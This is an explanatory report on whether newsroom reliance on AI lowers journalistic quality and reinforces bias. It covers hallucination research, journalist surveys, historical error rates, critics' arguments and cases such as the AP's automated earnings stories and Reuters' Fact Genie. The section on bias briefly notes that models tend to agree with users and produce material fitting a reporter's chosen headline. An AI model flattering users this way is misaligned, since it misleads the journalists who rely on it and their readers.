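# Does Reliance on AI Lower the Quality of Journalism and Reinforce Bias?

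## How newsrooms use AI, and what quality and bias mean

In journalism, artificial intelligence (AI) means using software for work that reporters and editors would otherwise do themselves, such as transcribing interviews, searching documents, writing copy and deciding which stories a reader sees. News organisations have automated parts of this work for years. The pace changed after November 2022, when the US company OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that gave any journalist with a web browser a capable writing tool. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting what text is likely to come next.

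People in and around the news business disagree about how AI affects the news. Critics say that reliance on AI lowers editorial standards, because newsrooms publish machine errors and do less reporting, and that it reinforces biases in the text the models learn from. Defenders say that AI under ordinary editorial supervision can make news more accurate and let newsrooms cover more places and subjects. A third group says the effect depends on what a newsroom uses AI for, who checks the output and how it uses the time saved.

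### Drafting, summarising and selecting

Drafting turns notes or data into a story. A reporter might paste notes from a council meeting into a chatbot and ask for six paragraphs. Some companies go much further, such as HeyWire AI, a California start-up that advertises a "fully autonomous" news generator. Toff and Simon used HeyWire AI's articles in *Or they could just not use it?*, a study of how readers react to AI labels.

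Summarising turns a finished story into a shorter version, such as a headline, bullet points or a phone alert. The publisher does not always control this step. In early 2025, Apple suspended an AI service that condensed news alerts after it sent users inaccurate alerts under the BBC's logo. The case appears in the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*.

Selecting means choosing leads, documents, sources and articles, including the order of stories on a homepage. An investigative reporter with hundreds of court filings can ask an AI tool what they contain and read only the ones it cites. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this kind of work with 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Selection is the hardest of these uses to supervise because a missed document is harder for an editor to notice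 than a bad sentence.

Older newsroom automation used templates. A journalist wrote sentences with blanks, and software filled them from a table with details such as the company's name, its quarterly profit, and whether profit "rose" or "fell". The Associated Press's automated earnings reports began this way. Such a system produces errors when the data or the rules are wrong, but it cannot invent a quotation. An LLM writes each sentence from scratch, so it can handle interview notes and legal filings that no template would fit, but it can also write things that no source supports.

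### Why language models hallucinate

A hallucination is a fluent statement by an AI system that is false or that its source material does not support. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces the problem to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and nothing in that text marks a sentence as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date appears rarely or never in the text, the model can only produce a plausible one. News is full of such facts, including the age of a witness, the vote on a planning application and the exact words of a spokesman.

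In the later stage, developers test models and mostly grade them on the share of questions they get right, so a guess can earn a point and "I don't know" never does. OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of factual questions. The older one declined to answer 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The two got about the same share right, and the newer one made fewer errors almost entirely because it left more questions unanswered.

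Models have since got much better. On the late-2026 version of a test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result, answering 79% of questions correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, so a model can have a low rate because it often declines to answer.

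Journalists more often supply the documents themselves, a situation that recall tests also leave out. Hagar and colleagues put five questions, ranging from broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's NotebookLM, a tool that cites passages from the files a user uploads. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination, including 40% of those from ChatGPT, 40% from Gemini and 13% from NotebookLM. A few contained fabricated quotations. More often than they got names or numbers wrong, the tools described a document in ways its text did not support, such as saying it was written for a general audience, or presented an opinion as fact, as with a senator's view of TikTok's dangers at a hearing. One researcher coded all the answers, which covered a single topic and came from mid-2025 tools, so the percentages are rough and probably out of date. The pattern of errors is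 more useful.

### What counts as quality

"Quality" is too loose a word to test because it covers several properties, and a story can have some without the others. A story is accurate if its names, figures, dates and events match the facts, which a checker can establish from records. Its quotations are faithful if the speaker used the words inside the quotation marks and the story keeps their sense, which a checker can confirm from a recording or transcript. A story is complete if it contains what a reader needs to understand the matter; an omission can make it misleading even when every sentence is true. It is well sourced if a reader can tell who or what each claim comes from. A story that presents a senator's opinion as fact is poorly sourced even if the senator was right.

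Original reporting means finding something out by interviewing people, attending events or obtaining documents, rather than rewording what others have published. A website that rewrites press releases without error would do perfectly on accuracy but very badly on original reporting. So a tool can improve one kind of quality while the newsroom that uses it gets worse on another.

### What counts as bias

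Bias can mean four things here. Slant is wording or framing that favours one political side or group. Stereotyping is describing people by assumptions about their group. Researchers can test for it by changing only a person's name or sex in the instructions to an AI system and comparing the resulting texts. Narrow sourcing is the use of a small range of people, documents and outlets, in one story or across a body of coverage. Homogenisation means that coverage by different outlets becomes more alike. Detecting it requires comparing articles, because each may be fair and accurate even if all of them make the same choices.

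*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in newsrooms, describes editorial power as the power to select, order and frame information as well as to write it. On that view, a newsroom could remove every loaded adjective from its AI-written copy and still produce a biased front page through its choice and order of stories. Automation bias is a separate problem, the human tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

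Most of these kinds of bias existed long before LLMs. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, report that government officials made up 36.7% of the news sources in a large study of US newspapers, and business representatives another 19.4%. An AI tool that favours official sources may be copying an existing bias, and the question is whether it makes that bias worse.

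Readers' opinions cannot settle these questions. Toff and Simon showed Americans the same AI-generated news articles with or without a label disclosing the use of AI. On average, people found the labelled news less trustworthy, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Listing an article's sources largely cancelled the loss of trust. Readers also rate accuracy without seeing the recording or the court file. An invented quotation can read as smoothly as a real one, so a high rating shows only that a text seems plausible.

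### How many journalists use AI, and what they fear

In one of the more careful surveys, the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, questioned a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists between August and November 2024. It found that 56% used AI for work at least once a week and 16% had never used it. Most of the use was modest. In a typical month, 49% used AI for transcription or captions, 33% for translation and 30% for grammar or copy-editing. Fewer used it for story research (22%), writing parts of articles such as headlines (16%) or first drafts (10%). Survey results depend a good deal on wording. This survey counted simple rule-based automation as AI, and the journalists reported less use when they answered a general question before seeing a list of 31 tasks.

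Of the same journalists, 62% saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, and 15% saw it as a large or very large opportunity. *Gulf between AI journalism hype and concerns at the coalface revealed* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that 81% were strongly concerned about accuracy, and the Reuters Institute reports that 57% were "extremely" concerned. Among those who used AI every day, 48% saw a large threat and 45% a large opportunity. Using the tools may have reassured them, or enthusiasts may use the tools more; a single survey cannot show which. Newsroom rules lagged behind these concerns, especially on bias. 44% said their main outlet had guidelines on human oversight of AI, and 27% said it had any on bias and fairness.

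Surveys from 2026 point to further growth in AI use. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports that 21% of the nearly 1,900 journalists Cision polled in 19 markets said they did not use AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. The most common uses were brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%), research and fact-checking (43%) and transcribing or summarising interviews (41%). Cision sells services to the public relations (PR) industry, and Abramo writes from the company's side. Cision's announcement, *PR Emerges as the Primary Source for Journalists in High-Pressure Newsrooms* (2026), led with the finding that 66% of journalists rely on PR material for story ideas, a result that suits its commercial interests.

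Other firms that serve the PR trade also report rising use, though their figures differ. In Australia, Medianet found that 54% of journalists used generative AI, up from 37% in 2024. Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade* reported that Muck Rack, a PR software company, put use at 82%, up from 77%. The rise is more believable than any single figure. Answers about fear depend even more on the question asked. Medianet found that 93% were concerned about AI's effect on the quality of journalism. Muck Rack's survey covered many worries facing the profession, and MediaPost's *Journalists Sound Off* reported that 26% named unchecked AI. All these figures depend on what journalists are willing to admit. AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, offer a separate check on published newspaper articles, but they also make errors.

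### How often journalists erred before AI

An error rate for AI means little without a human baseline, the error rate of comparable journalism made without AI. Researchers have measured such baselines since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley mailed 1,000 articles from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them and asked them to mark the mistakes. They found errors in 46% of the articles. Later researchers copied the method. The writer Jonathan Stray reproduces a table of eight such studies up to 2005, which found errors in 41% to 61% of stories.

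Scott Maier of the University of Oregon and Philip Meyer ran the largest of these studies. They sent each of 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers to one of its main sources, and 3,287 (68%) replied. Sources found at least one plain factual error in 48% of the stories, and at least one error of any kind in 61% when subjective errors, such as a distorted emphasis or a missing fact, were included. The most common factual error was misquotation, in 21% of stories, followed by wrong headlines (15%) and wrong numbers (13%). Sources said that 28% of stories lacked essential information. They judged most of the mistakes to be small, rating the severity of factual errors at an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

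Porlezza and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2008 with regional newspapers in Switzerland and Italy. Sources found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories and 52% of the Italian ones, but only 15% of the Italian sources replied, too few for firm conclusions.

People named in a story are not neutral judges of it, and may call an unwelcome emphasis an error. In a 1982 American study, reporters often stood by their work, and the author attributed much of the supposed error to differences of opinion. But touchy sources don't fully explain the high error rates. In Ireland, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found 25 free of error.

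These figures are from a time when newspapers had larger staffs, and they are not directly comparable with tests of AI. The 30% of answers with a hallucination in the TikTok experiment is lower than Maier's 48%, but the two studies measured different things. The experiment counted statements that the documents did not support in short, unedited answers, while Maier counted everything a source thought was wrong in a finished, edited article. AI errors that reach print may also add to human errors rather than replace them.

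A low count of published corrections is weak evidence of accuracy in any newsroom, whether or not it uses AI. Maier, writing in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, followed 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors and counted corrections to 23 of them. Only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about the mistake. Sources said they had complained about 130 of the stories, and the papers printed four corrections to those.

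## The case that AI lowers standards and reinforces bias

Journalists' unions are the most organised critics of AI in American newsrooms. The NewsGuild-CWA represents 27,000 media workers in North America, including staff at The New York Times, Reuters and Politico. In December 2025 it launched a campaign called "News, Not Slop", using the slang term for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. The union wants contracts that protect jobs and keep a human behind every story. Its launch statement, *Standing Up to Protect Journalism from AI Slop* (2025), does not call for a ban, and in it Mark Olalde, a ProPublica reporter who helps negotiate his union's contract, calls AI "a tool that can support our work". The NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, more bluntly advises publishers not to "lean into the very unpopular thing", as quoted in Tameez's *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting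 an AI onslaught* (2026).

Other critics object mainly to AI drafting. In February 2026 Chris Quinn, editor of The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, told readers that an AI "rewrite" desk was turning reporters' notes into drafts. Phil Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, wrote that an editor who took writing away from reporters "should just resign". The American Press Institute, a nonprofit that advises newsrooms, complained that Quinn had not explained how AI improved the journalism. The Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes both reactions. Weeks later, Tani's *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (2026) reported that one of the Associated Press's leaders on AI had told staff that resistance was "futile". An independent journalist writing in The Handbasket rejects such talk as an idea that technology companies are pushing.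 In *Why We're Banning AI*, the magazine Current Affairs announced a ban on AI to protect "human thought and creativity".

These critics, and the researchers who share their worries, argue that AI both lowers the quality of news and reinforces bias. Each argument has implications that a newsroom or a researcher could check.

### Errors that editors miss

Editors look for signs of trouble in copy, such as a garbled sentence or a name spelled two ways. In a careless reporter's copy, bad facts and bad prose often come together. An LLM's invented quotation shows none of these signs, so an editor can find the error only by checking the notes or the recording. Editors at The Plain Dealer told CJR that quotations are what AI most often gets wrong. If the problem is that AI invents details in fluent prose, the mistakes that survive editing should be plausible details such as quotes, dates and job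 titles, and editors who read without the source material should catch few of them. Misquotation was also the most common factual error in Maier's study of newspapers, long before LLMs, so critics need to show that AI drafting makes it more common.

One argument is that reporters check facts less carefully when AI writes the draft. A reporter writing from notes has to find each fact before putting it on the page, but one checking a finished draft can look up only the facts that seem doubtful, and a smooth draft raises few doubts. After fifty good drafts, the reporter looks up even fewer. This is automation bias, and it implies that checking gets weaker as the tools get better, because errors become too rare to keep people alert. Reporters would then spend less time on each draft, and change less of it, as the months pass. If an editor ran a trial and planted errors in some drafts, reporters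 would miss more of them late in the trial than at the start.

Thorough checking avoids the problem but uses up the time that AI was supposed to save. Editors in Australia made this point in Davis and Attard's *The morass is just getting ... deeper and deeper and deeper*, a two-round interview study. Between July and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 11 editors and one product manager from eight news organisations. Between August and November 2024, they interviewed 13 editors and six product managers from 14 organisations, including most of those from the first round, and then held a day-long workshop with 16 people. They coded the transcripts by theme.

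In 2023 none of the organisations had tried publishing AI-generated material. A year later a few had done so in low-risk cases, such as a commercial radio network that used synthetic voices for local weather and fuel prices. Most used AI only for internal jobs such as transcription and summaries. They held back because they doubted that the tools were worth the effort and worried about the integrity of the news and their audience's trust. One workshop participant questioned the value of a tool if somebody then had to go through the copy, check another source and spend twice as long. Others found AI's output bland and much the same from one piece to the next. Larger organisations had more money for better tools and had gone further with AI than smaller ones, but they were just as worried about integrity.

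These interviews record fears as well as effects. Almost none of the editors had published AI-written news, so few could have seen it harm their own coverage, and their worries had eased between the two rounds of interviews. The researchers chose people who ran newsrooms or AI projects, and heard about junior journalists' fears for their jobs second-hand. Many participants thought they could mostly control hallucinations and bias. They were more afraid that technology companies would keep readers inside chatbots built on news the companies had scraped.

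### Writing as part of reporting

Some critics say that AI drafting would do harm even if every draft were accurate. Jude Russo, managing editor of The American Conservative, makes this argument most fully in The Lamp's *The Electronic Rewrite Man*. Editors ask young reporters to write short items, he says, because putting the facts in order teaches them to think about news. It also shows them "what you should have asked in an interview but didn't". For example, a reporter writing up a council meeting on a housing scheme might reach the paragraph on cost, realise that she never asked who will pay for the new road, and call the council. A chatbot given the same notes can produce six smooth, accurate paragraphs that never mention the road, and nobody would have had reason to notice the omission.

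Reporters who no longer write can feel that their editors are turning them into stenographers, according to the American Press Institute's *Being ‘Team Human’ when talking about AI*. A column published by MTSU, a university in Tennessee, argues that The Plain Dealer has taken decisions about how to tell a story away from reporters.

The main reply is that newspapers separated reporting from writing long before AI. Once newspapers had telephones, reporters known as legmen called in their facts and "rewrite men" in the office turned them into stories. Russo tells this history himself and concedes that many very good reporters cannot write. In a message quoted by the American Press Institute, Aimee Rinehart, who manages AI projects at the Associated Press, told colleagues that one person is rarely skilled at both reporting and writing. The newsletter News Machines points out that The Washington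 Post edited Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein's Watergate stories so heavily that only a fraction of the reporters' own words may have reached print. It adds that reporters who build searchable databases often write almost no prose.

So reporters can do excellent work without writing the final text. But a rewrite man was also a journalist, and if the legman had forgotten to ask who would pay for the road, the rewrite man could send him back to find out. Someone who builds a database notices its empty cells. In each case, a person has to fit the facts together and can get stuck when one is missing. A newsroom could recover some of this check by having the AI tool list missing facts before drafting, which would answer a good part of Russo's objection.

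Experiments on writing with AI test part of the argument. The result that most helps the critics comes from a study in which people who wrote essays with an LLM remembered less of their own text than people who wrote unaided or with a search engine. They also showed less engagement on an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), which cites this result, notes that the sample was small. Its own experiment found that people misremember which ideas and passages were theirs and which came from AI.

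*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) tested an AI writing tool that used people's own highlights from a text to personalise its help. People who used it relied on the AI more than a baseline group did (an average score of 0.92 against 0.71), edited less and wrote shorter drafts. They also felt less ownership of the text, rating it 3.7 on average against 4.8 in the baseline group, but did not report making less effort. Reporters may therefore edit AI drafts least when the tool feels most like their own voice.

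Writers can lose their sense of ownership even as their writing improves. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which paragraph-length AI suggestions improved both quality and productivity, while sentence-length ones did not improve quality. The people who gained also felt less satisfaction and less ownership. According to research cited in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), requiring more of writers, such as longer prompts, can restore some of that sense of ownership. A reporter who gives the tool full notes and a clear angle may feel more ownership of the story than one who gives it only a press release.

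AI can also change what a writer meant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives examples in which a model removed parts of a person's draft or substantially reframed them. It includes a writing study of 100 people, which separated those who generated less than 40% of their text with an LLM from heavier users. Participants chose how much to use the LLM, so differences between the groups may reflect the people as much as the tool. The researchers also took first drafts that people had revised before LLM assistants were common and had a model revise them. That comparison is cleaner because both revisions started from the same text.

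Together, the experiments give good reason to think that people know an AI-drafted text less well than one they wrote. They do not show that reporters who use AI drafts leave more questions unasked, because remembering less of an essay is different from failing to notice a gap in one's notes. A direct test would be to give reporters the same notes with a fact missing, have half write the story and half edit an AI draft, and count how many in each group asked about the gap. Without such a result, Russo's claim about unasked questions is plausible but unproven.

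Writers disagree about which part of the work to give to AI. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) summarises research finding that, when content matters most, writers tend to resist AI help with planning but accept it for turning ideas into words. The Plain Dealer divides the work in roughly this way. By contrast, Chad Davis, chief innovation officer at Nebraska Public Media, stopped using AI for writing because it was not good enough, but kept using it for research and brainstorming, Poynter (2026) reports.

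### Cheap text and the pull of volume

News sites that depend on advertising earn money from visits. Rewriting a press release used to take an hour or more, but with AI it can take minutes. A publisher can then earn more from ten thin stories than from one that took a week to report, so managers start to expect more stories, and each one gets less attention.

Fortune shows how strong the incentive can be. Its journalist Nick Lichtenberg has published more than 600 AI-assisted stories, and produced more in six months than any colleague did in a year. AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20% of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025. Lichtenberg often uploads press releases or analysts' notes to AI tools, edits the drafts and checks them against the original documents, though he admits he is less thorough than a magazine fact-checker. One story took 10 minutes to get online. These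 details come from a Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* summarises. In the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, Lichtenberg defends the method, saying it should be "a journalist's dream" to have machines gather raw material for checking.

The most extreme cases are publishers with almost no newsroom. *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes a company run by three Australian brothers that bought dozens of legitimate news publications. It published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, and after the website Futurism investigated, it admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". This is closer to fraud than to ordinary newsroom practice, but cheaply produced text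 made that scale possible.

The critics' argument holds only if output per reporter rises while the number of interviews, documents and new facts in each story falls. Higher output alone might mean that newsrooms are covering places and subjects that nobody covered before. If the critics are right, more stories should also rely on a single press release. Newsrooms published many rewritten press releases before AI, so a researcher would have to compare the same newsroom before and after it adopted the tools.

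### Skills and accountability

Russo also worries that AI will leave newsrooms with weaker editors. Young reporters learn what is newsworthy by writing small stories, badly at first. If AI takes over those stories, they will get less practice, and in ten or twenty years the people checking AI drafts will have weaker judgment and catch fewer problems than those who do it now. One could test this by comparing how well reporters who began their careers with AI drafting, and earlier recruits with the same years of experience, find the story in raw notes without AI. The writing experiments do not follow reporters over a career, and a fall in skill could also come from shrinking newsrooms, which have fewer senior people to teach juniors.

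The history of rewrite desks is a weaker reply to this concern than to the one about unasked questions, because the old system kept one group of people writing all day and an AI desk may leave nobody writing. Quinn's answer, he told CJR, is that newsrooms could give the rewrite job to reporters just out of college, who would learn what makes a good story. They would see many stories, but a new graduate is also the person least likely to notice what an AI draft has left out. Fast Company Middle East expects reporters to become operators of writing bots, and asks whether people who are good at both reporting and writing will have to choose between them.

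One argument is that AI makes it less clear who answers for a story. A byline gives readers and sources someone to call, and a reporter who wrote every sentence can usually say where each fact came from. When AI writes the draft, the reporter may not know why a sentence is there, and if people misremember which passages they wrote, she may not be aware of that gap. Some publishers also drop the reporter's name. A Tacoma News Tribune feature about a man and his golden retriever reappeared a few weeks later in choppy prose and without its author's byline. The newspaper's owner, McClatchy, had run it through a tool built on Anthropic's Claude that repackages articles for different formats and audiences, according to a Northwest Labor Press report quoted in Phillips's *AI, meet CBA*.

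Unions have used their contracts to hold publishers accountable for how they use AI. Politico's managers used AI to generate coverage of the Democratic National Convention and made a deal with Capital AI to produce reports automatically. According to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, they did not give the union the notice its contract required. The union took the company to arbitration and won, in one of the first major US rulings on AI and journalists' work. In October 2026, journalists at two Ohio newspapers withheld their bylines over an AI tool from their owner, USA Today Co. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) says they want their names off the stories on which the tool appears.

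These disputes show that journalists care about control over their names and their work, but they are not evidence of how often AI causes errors. Unions also have jobs to protect, and journalists worried about losing status before ChatGPT. Peña-Fernández, Meso-Ayerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Without journalists, there is no journalism*, reviewed 223 texts on AI and automation in the media and found journalists torn between fear of that loss and the prospect of relief from routine work. Lichtenberg, who now usually signs his AI-assisted stories himself, accepts responsibility for them as any bylined reporter does. If accountability is fading, we would expect newsrooms to correct AI-assisted stories more slowly than others, and reporters to be unable more often to give the source of a disputed sentence.

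### Bias learned from past coverage

LLMs learn from text that includes decades of news. If crime stories in that text usually opened with the police account, an LLM drafting a new one from mixed notes will tend to do the same unless told otherwise. When newsrooms publish the result, it can become training text for later models and strengthen the pattern. A researcher could test for this by giving the same notes to reporters and to a model, then comparing whom each version quotes first and at greatest length. To support the claim, the AI version would have to favour officials more than the reporters' versions did.

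Mattis and de Vreese (2025), in *Breaking the News?*, reviewed research on AI in newsrooms to see how AI might weaken journalism's ability to counter disinformation. They searched two academic databases for studies of how journalists use and disclose AI, then added 39 recent papers and reports, for a total of 127 relevant publications. They looked for risks at each stage, from gathering news to distributing it, and named four: loss of editorial control, lower quality, greater economic pressure and loss of audience trust.

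On bias, Mattis and de Vreese stress that journalists can hardly inspect what most models have learned, particularly in tools bought from outside companies. They add that propagandists could exploit this by pushing a hashtag or a story online until a newsroom's automated trend tool picked it up as news. Much of the research on journalists that they reviewed is based on interviews and other qualitative work, so it shares the limits of the Australian study. They also write that many of the risks are "only beginning to materialize".

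Critics also say that AI tools favour prominent, institutional and English-language sources. Governments, universities and large companies publish a lot online, and other sites link to it, so their material appears more often in a model's training data and is easier for search tools to find. Both are likely to miss a tenants' group with no website. A reporter who asks for experts on flooding in Bangladesh may get a list of professors in Britain and the United States. The bias should show up if someone asks the same question in English and in Bengali and compares the sources, or counts how many of the suggested people live where the story takes place.

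Models also tend to go along with the person using them, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. Lichtenberg sometimes begins with a headline of his own and asks an AI tool to write something based on it. A human researcher might tell him that the headline was wrong, while an AI tool is more likely to return material that fits it. A simple check is to give a tool the same documents with two opposite headlines and see whether it writes a confident story for each. In Convulsions' *AI Didn't Write This*, a reporter since 1985 who otherwise recommends AI for research worries that modern technology is also more likely to confirm what readers already believe than to challenge it.

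The last argument is that newsrooms that depend on the same few models may make the same mistakes. Reporters working separately tend to make different mistakes, so a reader who compares two newspapers has some chance of noticing one. If both newspapers give the same press release to the same model, they may leave out the same fact, and the reader will take their agreement as confirmation. Mattis and de Vreese point to journalism's growing dependence on a few American technology companies, which newsrooms can find hard to leave once they have built their work around a tool.

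Newspapers already share errors when they print the same wire story. But a wire story carries the agency's name, and the agency can send a correction to every client. Stories drafted by the same AI model usually carry no sign that they came from the same model. If the critics are right, outlets that use the same model should grow more alike in wording, sources and mistakes than outlets that use different ones. The effect should be weakest where reporters add their own interviews and strongest in rewritten press releases, which already contained little original reporting.

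## The case that AI makes journalism more accurate and broader

AI's defenders have their longest record of success in rewriting press releases, the work where critics expect it to do the most harm. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has used software to write up company earnings since 2014. Defenders take this as proof that machines make fewer mistakes than people in routine work. They also argue that AI can catch reporters' mistakes and lets newsrooms investigate and cover things they could not otherwise afford. They object when critics compare AI with an ideal newsroom instead of a real one. Much of their evidence comes from the organisations that built the tools.

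### Earnings stories at the Associated Press

Listed companies in the United States report their revenue and profit every three months. Before automation, the AP aimed to publish 130 words within 15 to 20 minutes of each announcement, and its reporters wrote about 300 of these stories a quarter. The agency had stopped covering many smaller companies during the job cuts of the 2000s.

Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* explains how the new system turns data into text. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research, a financial data company, collect figures from company filings and press releases. A program called Wordsmith then compares them with last year's results and Wall Street forecasts. Philana Patterson, an AP business editor, and her colleagues had to write the rules in advance, including exact ranges for how far earnings must differ from a forecast before the gap counts as large.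 The size of the gap affects word choice and whether the headline mentions it. Wordsmith picks verbs partly at random from an approved list, with "misses" turning up more often than "falls short of". When FedEx lost $895 million in one quarter, the program opened with the loss, then gave adjusted earnings of $2.66 a share against a forecast of $2.70 and added that revenue "also" fell short.

By early 2015 the AP was producing more than 3,000 of these stories a quarter, the fastest of them a minute after the data came out. Editors read every draft in the first quarter. After that, the AP published most stories without an editor reading them first, but reporters always added their own work to stories on 80 companies, and editors reviewed those on another 220.

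The AP says accuracy improved. In *Automated earnings stories multiply*, White's interview for the agency's own website, Patterson said there were "far fewer errors" than when reporters wrote the stories by hand. She told Nieman Reports that only two published errors came from the algorithm itself, but declined to give exact error rates. Lou Ferrara, the AP executive who oversaw the project, told Columbia University's Tow Center, for its guide to automated journalism, that the share of earnings stories with errors had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because typos and transposed digits had disappeared.

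The best-known figure in the defenders' case is an AP executive's estimate of his own project. Nobody outside the AP measured the error rate, and Ferrara did not explain what counted as an error. His 7% for human reporters is far below the 48% of stories in which Maier's sources found factual mistakes, so the AP was probably counting a narrower class of error, or only the errors it noticed. A fall in the rate is still easy to believe, because software avoids the mistakes people make when copying numbers quickly.

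The number of stories with errors can rise even when the error rate falls. At a 7% error rate, about 21 of 300 stories a quarter would contain errors, while at 1%, 35 of 3,500 would. A defender of AI would answer that readers also got more than 3,400 correct stories instead of 279.

Most of the remaining mistakes came from bad data. In July 2015 Netflix split each of its shares into seven, which cut the price of one share without making any investor poorer. The data did not reflect the split, so Wordsmith reported that the share price had fallen 71% and that earnings had missed forecasts. The program did not flag such a fall as odd. The AP corrected the story, but uncorrected copies stayed online at other outlets.

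The automated stories also lacked detail. An AP reporter who wrote his own FedEx story attributed the drop in revenue to lower fuel surcharges, a strong dollar and a change in pension accounting. Wordsmith's version included none of these causes, because the AP could not get such details into the right format fast enough. The agency kept the stories simple to protect their accuracy. For most of the companies, though, the alternative was no AP story.

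Finance researchers Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu found that even these plain stories affected trading. They studied 2,433 smaller firms whose earnings the AP had not covered before. The agency added the firms in stages because automation made coverage cheap, not because they had become more newsworthy, so a change in trading after the stories began was probably due to the stories. Trading in a firm's shares rose by 11% on average in the two days after an earnings announcement, according to Simmons (2017), writing for Stanford's business school. Investors could also buy or sell more shares without moving the price. The stories contained no new information, so the benefit came from showing public facts to more people. This is the best independent evidence that automated coverage is useful, but the researchers did not measure its accuracy. DeHaan said it was crucial that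 the AP's data came from a source that people had vetted.

### From templates to language models

Wordsmith filled in sentences under fixed rules, so a newsroom can correct an error permanently by changing the rule that caused it. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used similar software to write profiles of 52,000 schools. Most of the first drafts had errors, usually a figure in the wrong place. Editors marked up the drafts, developers changed the code, and the same mistakes did not come back.

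An LLM, by contrast, may produce two different texts from the same document, so a better instruction makes a mistake rarer without ruling it out. LLMs can also make mistakes when their data are correct, as Hagar and colleagues found with the TikTok documents. The AP's record therefore shows little about LLM error rates, but it does support the more limited claim that a newsroom can automate safely when the input is clean, the task is narrow and journalists test the system for months before relying on it.

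The news agency Reuters has tried to meet those conditions with an LLM. Between 250 and 300 of its journalists publish about 100,000 business alerts a month, one-line items that traders act on at once. For *From lab to newsroom*, Gupta (2025) interviewed the people behind Fact Genie, the tool that helps write these alerts. A program first filters out press releases that contain no news. An LLM then reads the rest and proposes alerts, and a journalist checks each one and decides whether to publish it. Chris Peters, who edits the agency's fast news, said the tool scans a document in under five seconds and the first alert often goes out within six.

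If the scan takes most of its five seconds, the journalist has only a second or two to compare the alert with the release. That may be enough for an experienced journalist checking one profit figure, but probably not for a central bank statement whose qualifications matter. Peters said the tool simplifies such statements better than any human does.

The Los Angeles Times used a program called Quakebot to draft a story from each official earthquake alert. A staff member read the draft and published it with a click. This quick check failed in May 2015, when sensors in California picked up large earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the US Geological Survey wrongly reported three earthquakes in California. According to the Tow Center guide, the newspaper published a story about each of the three, although nobody in the state had felt anything.

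Reuters first tried Fact Genie live with ten senior journalists and expanded its use once they had shown that it was reliable. Peters gave no error rate for the tool or for the alerts that people wrote before it, but he said junior journalists now work much faster and meet the agency's standards more easily. In another project, Reuters' parent company built a tool to write AI synopses. Junior editors got faster, but senior editors took longer because they analysed the AI's choices and reread the original text. The junior editors may have been faster partly because they checked less.

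Reuters has since also used the tool to write some "urgents", the opening paragraphs of breaking stories, its editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, said in March 2026 (Roush, 2026). A paragraph contains more claims that need checking than a headline does.

### AI as a fact-checker

AI can also check people's writing for errors, which avoids many of the critics' objections because a reporter still does the reporting and writing. Der Spiegel, a German news magazine, has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments but still cannot check every article it publishes. In late 2024 it was testing an AI tool to help, according to the Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel*.

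A fact-checker pastes an article into a tool, and an LLM picks out verifiable statements, such as those containing names, dates and places. The tool looks for evidence for or against each statement, both on the web and in what the model learned in training, and gives the statement a confidence score. It flags low-scoring statements and provides sources. If an article gave 1991 as the year two countries signed a treaty and reliable websites gave 1990, the fact-checker would see the sentence highlighted next to a link. The fact-checker then investigates and decides whether the article is wrong.

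This method suits facts that are already public. A reporter's exclusive has no support on the web, so the tool may flag the most valuable sentence in the article as doubtful. A mistake that dozens of websites have copied would get a good score, and fact-checkers who look only at flagged statements would miss it, which is another example of automation bias. The case study presents the tool's gains in speed and accuracy as hopes and gives no figures for errors caught or false alarms.

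Two studies measure how well AI finds errors, though neither followed a working newsroom. The first, *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026), comes from researchers at Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper publisher. They sorted published corrections into types of error. Some types, such as wrong units and wrong Japanese characters produced by phonetic typing, rarely appear in tests of AI hallucination. The researchers then constructed realistic errors and tested LLMs on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52%.

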